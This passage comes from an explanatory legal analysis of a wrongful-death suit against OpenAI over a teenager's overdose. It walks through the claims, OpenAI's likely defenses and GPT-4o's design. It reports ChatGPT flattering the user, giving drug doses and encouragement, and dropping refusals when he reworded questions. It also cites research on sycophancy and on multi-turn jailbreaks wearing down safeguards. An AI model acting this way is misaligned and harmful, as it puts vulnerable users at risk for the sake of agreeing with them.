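- The injured person belongs to the group the law protects.

OpenAI could still rebut the presumption by showing that it acted with reasonable care.

The main law the family cites bans practicing medicine without a license. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT did this when it recommended doses, assessed Nelson's tolerance and predicted how drugs would affect someone of his weight. The family also cites a newer law that bans AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional, but it took effect seven months after Nelson died.

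The family would argue that the last two of the four conditions are met because the licensing law exists to protect people like Nelson from dangerous advice by unqualified advisers. To meet the second, it has to show that the illegal medical practice caused his death. Proving that ChatGPT had no license would not be enough, because the family must show that the advice itself caused the harm.

### Unfair competition

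California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The alleged unlicensed medical practice can also support a claim under this law, as an unlawful or unfair practice. The lawyers in the Lines complaint also allege that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safety systems routinely failed.

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if the practice cost them money or property. They can recover money they paid and ask for an injunction, but they cannot get damages. Lines says he lost the monthly fee for his ChatGPT Plus subscription. PPC Land does not report whether Nelson had a paid account. If Nelson never paid for ChatGPT, the family would have to show another financial loss.

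The claim under this law involves the least money, but it could have the largest effect on OpenAI's business. The Lines complaint bases its request for changes to ChatGPT on this law, and the Nelson family is probably doing the same with its request to pause ChatGPT Health.

### The claim against Altman

According to Daily Journal, the suit brings strict liability and negligence claims against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The negligent undertaking claim is against Altman alone. California law holds executives responsible for wrongs they personally direct or take part in, but not for everything their company does wrong.

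Someone who takes on a job that protects other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if the job originally belonged to someone else. The classic example is an outside inspector who agrees to check a factory's machines and carelessly misses a fault that injures a worker. The family has to prove that Altman took on work needed to protect ChatGPT's users, did it without reasonable care, and so contributed to physical harm. It also has to show at least one of three things: that his carelessness increased the risk, that he took over a duty OpenAI owed to the users, or that someone was harmed because they relied on him. The Lines complaint argues the first two.

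The family alleges that OpenAI owed its users a safe product and had assigned internal teams to set safety criteria, tests and timelines. It says Altman then took charge of that work to release GPT-4o a day before a rival's model, and ordered the teams to finish within days despite their objections.

This is an unusual use of the rule, and it may well fail. Choosing a launch date is an ordinary part of running a company. The family has to show that Altman took over the safety work, not just that he cut short the time for it. The Lines complaint alleges "on information and belief" that he was not supposed to be mainly responsible for this work. Lawyers use that phrase for facts they expect to prove but cannot yet document. Emails and testimony from the safety staff could supply the proof. Even then, the family would have to connect a hurried week in May 2024 to an answer ChatGPT gave more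 than a year later, after OpenAI had updated the model several times.

Altman's role would still matter if this claim failed. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorized it or approved it afterwards. Evidence that the chief executive overruled the safety staff would help the family meet that requirement against OpenAI. In the lawyers' press release, Dinielli explained the decision to sue Altman more bluntly, saying his rise "should not be without personal cost".

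### Wrongful death and survival

The last two claims determine who can recover money for the wrongs alleged in the other claims, and for which losses. They add no new accusations against OpenAI.

A wrongful death claim compensates close relatives for their own losses. These include funeral costs and the loss of the person's financial support, love and companionship, but not the relatives' grief. The family must show that they suffered such losses and that a wrongful act caused the death, which they would establish through the product liability or negligence claims.

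In California, the right to bring this claim belongs first to a surviving spouse, domestic partner or children. If there are none, as appears to be true for Nelson, the right passes to the people who would inherit without a will, normally the parents. Turner-Scott therefore qualifies, as would Nelson's father if he is alive. California generally expects everyone who qualifies to join in a single action.

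Scott probably does not qualify. A stepparent does not inherit from a stepchild without a will. The statute lets some other people, including stepchildren, sue if they depended financially on the person who died, but it does not mention stepparents. Legal adoption would change this, but press accounts call Scott a stepfather. If he did not adopt Nelson, OpenAI could ask the court to dismiss his wrongful death claim, however close the two were. Turner-Scott's claim would go ahead without him. Scott might have his own claim under the Unfair Competition Law if, for example, he paid for a ChatGPT subscription.

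The survival action carries on the claims Nelson could have brought had he lived. His estate's representative can bring it or, if there is none, the person who inherits the claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a suit over Alice Carrier's death, the plaintiff sues both for herself and as Alice's "successor-in-interest", which is the usual arrangement. Turner-Scott could do the same.

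The family can also seek punitive damages through the survival action, which California does not normally allow in a wrongful death claim. They would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include deliberate disregard of a known danger, so what OpenAI's leaders knew about GPT-4o's drug advice would matter more than how bad the advice was.

### What the family wants from the court

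Besides compensatory and punitive damages, the family wants an injunction. According to PPC Land, it would require fixed refusals for questions about illicit drugs, the automatic ending of conversations during a medical crisis, comprehensive safety warnings, and a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent third parties certify that it is safe.

Daily Journal instead describes the second of these as automatic shutdowns of conversations about illicit drug use, which would affect many more people. A rule for medical crises would have applied to the overdose report on May 17, while a rule for illicit drugs would also have ended most of the other drug conversations in Nelson's logs. The exact wording of the request would show which version the family wants.

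The word "illicit" leaves a gap in either version. Kratom was legal to possess in California, so a ban on discussing illicit drugs might not have covered the tolerance programs ChatGPT wrote for Nelson on May 2. It could have covered his last question, but only if the system treated Xanax, which many people take by prescription, as illicit.

eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* adds one more request, the removal of the model from consumer use. Since OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this would mainly affect other companies' products that use it.

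## OpenAI's response

OpenAI has commented on the case in two short press statements, one in January 2026, when SFGATE reported Nelson's death, and one in May 2026, when his family sued. The company called the death heartbreaking and did not dispute that the conversations took place. It did not say in either statement whether ChatGPT's advice was wrong or whether the advice contributed to the death.

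No press account through early December 2026 reports an answer, a demurrer or any other filing by OpenAI or Altman in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation*, though the court docket may include one that reporters missed. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. The parties can agree on a later date, and if the case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT suits, the judge overseeing them would set the schedule.

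OpenAI's defense in court could be quite different from its statements to reporters, which commit the company to very little. Its formal answer to the complaint has to include any affirmative defense, such as misuse of the product, that it wants to rely on at trial. For now, the best guide to those defenses is what OpenAI has filed in other cases, especially the one over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

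### The January and May statements

In January, OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, instead emailed a statement saying OpenAI's models "are designed to respond with care" to sensitive questions. She said this meant providing factual information, refusing or safely handling requests for harmful content, and encouraging people to seek real-world support. She added that OpenAI was working with clinicians and health experts to improve how its models respond to signs of distress.

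In the May statement, which Insurance Journal attributes to spokesman Drew Pusateri, OpenAI repeated its condolences and added that the conversations had taken place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". Pusateri also limited the claim about safeguards to "ChatGPT today". That was sensible, because several replies in the logs are hard to reconcile with Wood's description, but those replies are not evidence against a claim about the current product.

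OpenAI's condolences have little legal significance. Under California's Evidence Code, plaintiffs cannot use sympathy expressed to a victim's family as an admission of liability, though the code does not protect statements of fault. The rule may not cover remarks to the press, but OpenAI admitted no fault in its condolences.

OpenAI's point that Nelson used an earlier version of ChatGPT addresses the family's request for changes to ChatGPT better than its claim for damages. A judge has less reason to order changes to a model that ChatGPT users can no longer reach, but a jury awarding damages would judge the version Nelson used. OpenAI did not say what it had changed since then, or whether the current version would answer his last question differently. It would have had trouble making this point in January, because GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 13.

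OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care describes how people should use the chatbot. It doesn't answer the complaint that ChatGPT gave Nelson a Xanax dosage in milligrams. The company gave a similar reply in July 2026 to a suit by a Florida man who says ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

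OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health questions makes its position more awkward. SFGATE reports that in December 2025 Altman told the talk show host Jimmy Fallon about people who entered their symptoms into ChatGPT, learned which test to ask a doctor for, and were cured. OpenAI could fairly respond that the story involved a doctor. The interview also took place months after Nelson died, so it cannot have influenced him.

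The company's better evidence on this point would be the notice Nelson saw in the chat window, which warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice helps OpenAI somewhat against the failure to warn claims, but such a general warning doesn't suggest that the chatbot might recommend a dangerous combination of drugs.

The improvements OpenAI describes may not address what went wrong on May 31. In the version of the May statement that CBS News published, OpenAI said its safeguards "identify distress" and guide users to real-world help. Nelson's last known question was about nausea, and its tone was calm. To protect him, ChatGPT would have had to recognize a dangerous mixture of depressants, whatever his mood. OpenAI may have worked on this too, since it mentions clinicians as well as mental health experts, but neither statement refers to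 drug interactions.

### Using later improvements as evidence

Companies improve reasonably safe products as well as defective ones, so an improvement to ChatGPT after Nelson's death does not show whether the earlier version was defective. Whether the jury could hear about the improvement depends on which claim the family uses it to support.

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a repair or precaution made after an accident to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". Without the rule, a company might hesitate to fix a hazard for fear that the fix would be taken as an admission of fault. The rule would limit how the family could use OpenAI's new safeguards as evidence for its negligence claims.

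California's rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault doesn't apply to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a crash blamed the vehicle's aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger iron one. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that strict liability does not require culpable conduct, and that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product unsafe just to keep a repair out of evidence. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court took the same approach to warnings that a manufacturer adds later. The federal rule has expressly barred such evidence as proof of a product defect since 1997, so the family is better off on this point in state court.

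Because the family brings both kinds of claims, the judge could admit evidence of a later safeguard and tell jurors to consider it only for strict liability. Jurors may find that hard. The family could also use the evidence in the negligence claims for a purpose other than proving fault. For example, if OpenAI argued that a safer design was not feasible in 2025, the family could respond that the company introduced one soon afterwards.

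The judge can still exclude evidence that would mislead the jury or waste its time more than it would help. The retirement of GPT-4o would be weak evidence of a defect, since OpenAI's stated reason was that few people still used it. New protections for suicidal users would be only slightly more relevant. Evidence that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers questions about mixing depressants would help the family most, especially if OpenAI could have made the change to GPT-4o before May 2025. If the change required a more capable model, it would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have protected Nelson.

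### What OpenAI argued in the Raine case

The plaintiffs' lawyers who asked San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the early ChatGPT suits expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all of them. Those defenses are likely to resemble the ones in its November 2025 answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

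OpenAI also blamed Raine's conduct. According to TechSpot, it attributed his death to "improper use" of ChatGPT and said he had violated its terms of service. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the chatbot's warnings. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

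OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the Raine complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI could reasonably argue that Nelson's chats also need more context, since the public has seen only a few dozen of his many messages. The rest might contain many refusals and warnings, more bad advice, or both.

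### Misuse and rephrased questions

OpenAI could reasonably argue that Nelson misused ChatGPT. He was an adult who knew that it sometimes refused to discuss drugs, and at times he reworded or disguised his questions to get an answer. SFGATE reports that Turner-Scott herself accepts that taking the drugs was his choice, though she believes ChatGPT was a major contributor to his death.

To defeat a strict liability claim completely, however, a California defendant must prove that the misuse was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to show this. ChatGPT refused Nelson's first known drug question within seconds, so the company had evidently foreseen such questions and trained the model to handle them. Users also commonly reword a question after a refusal. OpenAI acknowledged another weakness in an August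 2025 blog post quoted by SFGATE, writing that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

OpenAI's argument is weakest for the night Nelson died. In the exchange SFGATE published, he asked about Xanax directly, without disguising anything or rephrasing a refused question. If the full log shows that ChatGPT had refused to answer the same question earlier that night, its case would be considerably stronger.

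A misuse defense could still reduce what OpenAI has to pay. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, and in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) the state's Supreme Court extended that approach to strict product liability. If a jury put the family's losses at $1 million and found Nelson 60% responsible, the family would recover $400,000. Reducing damages is a more realistic goal for OpenAI than winning outright on misuse, since a jury could easily think both Nelson's conduct and ChatGPT's responses were unreasonable.

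### The terms of use and usage policies

Two sets of OpenAI's rules applied to Nelson. The terms of use are the company's contract with its users. In the terms in effect in May 2025, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, and banned them from bypassing its safety measures. The separate usage policies set out what people may use OpenAI's products for, and OpenAI has changed them in ways that affect this case.

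| Period | Illegal activity | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (policies of January 29, 2025) | Users could not promote or engage in illegal activity, including developing or distributing illegal substances | Developers building on OpenAI's API could not provide tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional and disclosure that they were using AI |
| From October 29, 2025 | Users cannot use the services for illicit activities, goods or services | Nobody using OpenAI's services can provide tailored advice that requires a license without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional |

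When Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI's policies were blunter. The company warned that it had not fine-tuned its models to provide medical information and that people should never use them to diagnose or treat serious conditions.

In January 2026, SFGATE summarized the October version of the policies as banning the use of ChatGPT for "illicit activities, self-harm or the provision of tailored medical advice". OpenAI would have to rely on the earlier version, which addressed its rule on medical advice to developers, so a ChatGPT user did not break it by asking about his own nausea. The October wording is broader, but it still restricts providing advice, and Nelson was receiving it. The family could use the rule to argue that OpenAI knew personalized medical advice needed a professional's review and let ChatGPT give it without one.

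The October change led to reports that ChatGPT would stop giving health advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, said the reports were untrue and that the model's behavior had not changed. The family could cite his statement as a sign that the written policies did not reliably indicate what ChatGPT would do.

The ban on illegal activity applies to Nelson's conduct a little better, at least for alcohol and any Xanax he had without a prescription. But asking how a drug will affect you is not clearly the same as using ChatGPT to break the law. The ban on self-harm applies poorly, because his death was accidental and he often asked how to avoid an overdose. OpenAI's requirement that users under 18 have a parent's permission doesn't help the company either, because Nelson was 18 when he asked his first known question about drugs.

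OpenAI could still argue that the rephrased questions violated its ban on bypassing safety measures. But even a clear breach of the terms would not end the lawsuit. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use a contract to limit its strict liability for a buyer's injuries. The terms would still help OpenAI as evidence that it told Nelson not to rely on ChatGPT, if a jury believes he read them.

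### Warnings, earlier problems and other defenses

OpenAI would probably also point to ChatGPT's good answers, such as its first reply to the overdose report on May 17. Nobody has published a count of such answers for Nelson like the one OpenAI gave for Raine. Even a high count would only partly persuade, because ChatGPT sometimes followed a warning with the advice it had just warned against, and reportedly never told him to seek medical attention on May 31.

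ChatGPT did tell Nelson not to take Xanax if he had been drinking, which is OpenAI's best argument about that night. SFGATE concludes from the toxicology report that Nelson "did not follow ChatGPT's advice". The company could say that he ignored the most important instruction, but his family could answer that the advice was dangerous even without alcohol because he had taken kratom.

OpenAI's defense in the Raine case fits Nelson's earlier problems less well. SFGATE reports that his chat logs show anxiety, depression and heavy drug use to self-medicate. OpenAI could argue that he was likely to combine drugs whatever ChatGPT told him. But ChatGPT's memory included a note about his drug problem, so this history also supports the family's argument that it should have been more careful with him.

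Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That defense would be of little use in the Nelson case, because Nelson was both the user and the person harmed, and he told ChatGPT what he had taken. OpenAI has also argued in court that ChatGPT should not fall under product liability law, which would matter far more here.

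A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The family cites the law in its complaint, according to Insurance Journal, but OpenAI has not made that argument in either of its statements. Nelson died seven months before the law took effect, so OpenAI might dispute whether it applies. Even if the law applies, OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT's advice did not cause his death, or that Nelson was partly at fault.

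## Whether GPT-4o's design produced the advice

The family says ChatGPT gave Nelson dangerous advice because of how OpenAI designed GPT-4o. In their complaint, according to PPC Land, they blame five features: the model's memory, its human-like manner, its sycophancy, a short context window, and a design that encourages long conversations. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or safety. Nelson may instead have obtained the advice by working around refusals, or the model may have failed in a way that nobody at OpenAI chose.

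These explanations overlap. A model that drops its objections when a user rewords a question is both easy to work around and sycophantic, and its developers may have intended neither. OpenAI's knowledge and choices matter less for strict liability than for negligence and punitive damages.

### Memory

The model receives a saved note about a user's drug problem in the same form as a note about their favorite cuisine, and its training determines whether it responds to the drug note more cautiously. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o instead responded to the note about Nelson's drug problem with more personal drug advice.

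ChatGPT clearly tailored some of its answers to Nelson. Its May 13 description of a Xanax high and its cough-syrup plan both took his weight into account. Published accounts don't report whether it got his weight from memory or from what he typed in those chats.

The May 31 answer seems much less personalized. ChatGPT recommended 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams of Xanax, the usual starting dose for an adult with anxiety, so it may have repeated a standard figure. The saved notes could have made ChatGPT more likely to discuss drugs with Nelson at all, but they probably didn't determine the dose.

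The gaps in ChatGPT's memory may have mattered more that night. Nelson had asked about mixing alcohol and Xanax before, and on May 17, two weeks earlier, his friend had reported a huge Xanax overdose. Nelson's saved notes were full by the time he died, and ChatGPT doesn't add new notes to a full list until the user deletes some, so it may never have saved one about the overdose. The newer version of memory, which draws on past chats, could have supplied that information, but OpenAI first gave it to paying subscribers. Free users started getting a lighter version on June 3, 2025, three days after Nelson died. If he had a free account, ChatGPT may have had no access to the May 17 conversation when it recommended Xanax.

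### A human-like manner

GPT-4o wrote in the first person, sounded empathetic and told Nelson it would be there whenever he needed to talk. The complaint argues that this made it harder for him to judge its advice critically, because the advice seemed to come from someone he could trust.

Two months after Nelson's death, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That October, it described its work with more than 170 mental health experts in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that outside experts reviewed over 1,800 answers and that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones than GPT-4o. The work concerned mental health and emotional dependency,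 so it is only indirect evidence about drug advice.

Nelson was evidently attached to ChatGPT, but he told his mother he trusted its answers because it had access to everything on the internet, a reason he could also have given for trusting a search engine.

A friendly tone also can't explain why the advice was bad, because ChatGPT could have told Nelson just as warmly not to take the Xanax. The published part of the May 31 reply reads more like a patient leaflet than an affectionate message. ChatGPT's human-like manner therefore better explains why Nelson might have followed the advice than why ChatGPT gave it.

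### Sycophancy and the April 2025 update

Sycophancy can come from the way companies train their models. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which measure things such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. If users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, giving their ratings more weight can make the model more agreeable.

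An update made GPT-4o more sycophantic five weeks before Nelson died. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

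OpenAI thought the problem came from several changes that had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

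The withdrawn update can't explain the advice Nelson got in May. OpenAI had restored the older version by about April 29, and the first dated drug exchange after that, about a kratom tolerance plan, was on May 2. The cough-syrup conversation and the final conversation came about four weeks after the rollback. The February exchange about Xanax and cannabis came more than two months before the update.

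The complaint blurs the distinction between one GPT-4o update and the model as a whole. PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That line first appeared in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which used it to describe only the result of that update.

The older version could still have been sycophantic, and OpenAI wrote that it had discussed this risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The best example in the logs is the May 17 reply about blurred vision, in which ChatGPT gave Nelson the reassurance he asked for. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT quickly reversed its position whenever he expressed even mild displeasure.

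Research suggests that sycophancy was common across models. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model by challenging their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, usually from wrong to right, but in about 15% of cases from right to wrong. GPT-4o changed its answers slightly less often than the other two. These results weaken the argument that GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic, but they support the argument that its sycophancy was foreseeable.

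In another experiment, reported in *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write notes telling people to switch from one drug to another for safety reasons. The two drugs were the same medicine under its brand and generic names, and the models could correctly identify them as such. GPT-4o wrote the misleading note for all 50 drugs. When the researchers told it that it could refuse and asked it to recall the facts first, it rejected 94% of the requests. Writing a misleading note is different from answering a question about nausea, but the experiment supports the family in one respect, because it suggests that a fairly simple instruction can sometimes get a model to use information it already has.

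Sycophancy fits the May 31 exchange only partly. Nelson asked whether a small amount of Xanax could relieve his nausea, which hinted at the answer he hoped for. ChatGPT largely gave him that answer and added that Xanax could smooth out his high. But he didn't argue with ChatGPT or ask it to leave out the risks, and it did warn him about the combination.

### The context window and long conversations

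When a chat grows too long for the model's context window, the earliest messages drop out unless the software summarizes them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a compressed window, so that its earlier refusals and warnings disappeared and each new answer built on a chat history in which Nelson's drug use looked normal.

The word "compressed" has some basis. GPT-4o can process up to 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once, but according to OpenAI's 2025 price list, ChatGPT's limit was 8,000 for free users and 32,000 for Plus subscribers. The free limit is roughly 6,000 words, including ChatGPT's replies, which a ten-hour conversation could easily exceed. When Nelson asked about his vision on May 17, the friend's report of an overdose, made hours earlier, may have been too far back for GPT-4o to read.

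The final recommendation is hard to attribute to the limits of the context window, because ChatGPT's reply at 12:21 a.m. warned about mixing the drugs in the same message that suggested the dose of Xanax. Nelson had reported the 15 grams of kratom only minutes earlier. The remark about how people stop breathing came earlier in the same conversation and may or may not still have been in the window.

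The context window also can't explain why ChatGPT changed over several months, because even a large window covers only the current chat. If the refusals of 2023 and 2024 didn't affect later chats, it's more likely because the memory feature didn't save them.

Safeguards can also weaken while all the relevant text is still available. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that safety training may degrade in long exchanges. Its example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

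Independent research has found a similar decline in performance on ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave 15 models, including GPT-4o, instructions for tasks such as writing code, either all at once or one piece per message. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to make early assumptions and then stick to them. The conversations fit in the context window, so forgotten text wasn't the cause.

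Models can also become less safe over several messages. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, with automated attempts to get harmful answers. Attempts spread over several messages succeeded 26% to 93% of the time across the models, two to ten times the rate for single messages. The study didn't include GPT-4o, and its attacks were more deliberate than most of Nelson's questions, but it shows how often persistence can get harmful answers without much technical skill.

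This decline fits the two ten-hour conversations well, the one on May 17 and the one about cough syrup. In February, however, ChatGPT's safeguards failed after only a short exchange. Published accounts don't show how many messages came before the Xanax recommendation on May 31.

Two days after the family sued, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. In the company's tests of long single conversations, its new safety updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still failed. The work didn't cover drug use, but a similar summary of the May 17 overdose report would have given ChatGPT useful context two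 weeks later.

### Engagement

According to the complaint, OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations and get people to send more messages. By the end, Nelson was sending roughly 47 messages a day, and ChatGPT had encouraged him to keep texting.

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In its August 2025 post on what it optimizes for, it said that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, but also that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the measures it uses when it tests a new model on a small group of users. Engagement therefore played at least some part in its release decisions. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT.

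None of this shows that OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for keeping Nelson talking. People also use a product more when they find it useful, and the offers to continue may have had a more ordinary purpose. The first draft of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models encouraged follow-up questions in live chats, including whether the user wanted more detail. ChatGPT's offer to "troubleshoot further" on May 31 is consistent with that guidance.

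Engagement also poorly explains ChatGPT's worst omission that night, its failure to ask Nelson what else he had taken. Asking would have prolonged the conversation and might have revealed that he had been drinking. The family's argument is stronger for the cough-syrup exchange, in which ChatGPT suggested a playlist and offered to fine-tune the trip. In August 2025, after both conversations, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

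### The Model Spec of May 2024

The complaint's most specific evidence that OpenAI chose to let ChatGPT discuss drugs is the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first draft on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. According to PPC Land, the complaint says the document instructed the chatbot to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use, and to avoid sounding judgmental or preachy.

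OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) does contain those ideas, but the complaint makes them sound more specific to drugs than they are. The line about informing rather than influencing is in a general section on not trying to change people's minds, and the first example there is a user who believes the Earth is flat. The advice against preachiness is in another section on how to word a refusal.

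The draft does apply the principle to drugs in one example, in which a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. In the approved answer, the model explains that fentanyl is potent, that even small amounts can be dangerous, and that the user might benefit from treatment or support. OpenAI rejected an answer with much the same warning because it moralized, opening with a declaration that the model "cannot in good conscience" endorse the drug.

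Other parts of the draft conflict with the answers Nelson got. OpenAI wanted the model to answer medical questions with information but not "regulated advice", and to recommend a professional where appropriate. It also wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was markedly unclear, as Nelson's request about a "moderate amount" of Xanax arguably was. The draft barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm and from facilitating illegal activity. It contains no instruction to recommend doses for recreational drug use.

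ChatGPT also broke the rule that the complaint criticizes. When it told Nelson "You're doing this right", it was influencing him toward taking more. A model that followed the draft closely would probably have answered some of his drug questions, but with clearer warnings and no encouragement.

According to PPC Land's summary, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI programmed the chatbot to avoid shutting down conversations about drugs. The closest passage in the draft tells the model not to "change or quit the conversation", but it concerns mental health. OpenAI may have had other, unpublished instructions about drugs.

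The published draft also probably did not shape GPT-4o when it launched. OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts of the draft came from documents OpenAI had already used in training. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the same on the day of publication. Those earlier documents would be better evidence of why ChatGPT became more willing to discuss drugs.

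By the time Nelson died, the Model Spec was more closely connected to training. In May 2025 OpenAI listed agreement with the Spec among the factors it considers when setting reward signals. But it had revised the document that February, and it noted that the Spec discouraged sycophancy. To show that the Model Spec led to the May 31 advice, the family would have to rely on the version in force at the time and explain how an answer that conflicted with several of OpenAI's stated aims still resulted from the company's design.

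### The week of safety testing

Altman allegedly rushed to launch GPT-4o before Google, which was due to present its Gemini model on May 14, 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, and moving the launch to May 13 cut months of planned safety work to about a week. Staff had allegedly asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful or unwanted output from a model.

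There is good evidence that some of the testing was rushed. In a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, said the evaluations were done within a single week. The team member thought this was enough time to complete them but called the schedule "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes another source from the same report as saying, "We basically failed at the process." That person also said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

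OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

The one-week figure doesn't cover all the safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its public account of the model's testing, describes more than 100 outside red teamers who began in early March 2024, over two months before the launch. They continued until late June, so some of their testing came after the launch. OpenAI wrote that it also ran catastrophic-risk tests throughout training, with a final round before release. The one-week figure may refer to that final round, which would reconcile the two accounts.

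More time for those tests probably wouldn't have exposed the problem in Nelson's chats. The preparedness team tested for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in every other category. A model could pass these tests and still give poor advice about kratom and Xanax. More red teaming might have caught the problem, but only if the testers had asked about recreational drugs over many messages.

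The complaint also cites the departure of senior safety staff. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, so he can't have been describing the final tests first-hand.

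The Decoder reports that OpenAI's leadership set the launch date, but not that Altman personally overruled the safety staff. The family may also find the April 2025 update more useful to their case than the 2024 launch. On May 2, 2025, less than a month before Nelson died, OpenAI wrote in its explanation of the update that the safety tests it required before a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested answers about health and suicide, but its main barrier to release was aimed at people who wanted to hurt others, rather than at users like Nelson, whom a bad answer could hurt.

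### Evidence from inside OpenAI

The most direct way to compare the explanations would be for experts to rerun the May 31 conversation, changing one thing at a time. They could do this only if OpenAI had kept the version of GPT-4o that Nelson used, its standing instructions and the exact text the model received, including any saved notes. They would have to repeat each test many times because the same model can answer the same question differently.

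| Change to the conversation | What consistently safer answers would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the saved notes | Memory contributed to the advice |
| Keep only the kratom dose and the last question | The earlier conversation weakened the safeguards |
| Restore any messages that had dropped out | The context window was too short |
| Ask neutrally whether Xanax is safe after kratom | Sycophancy contributed |
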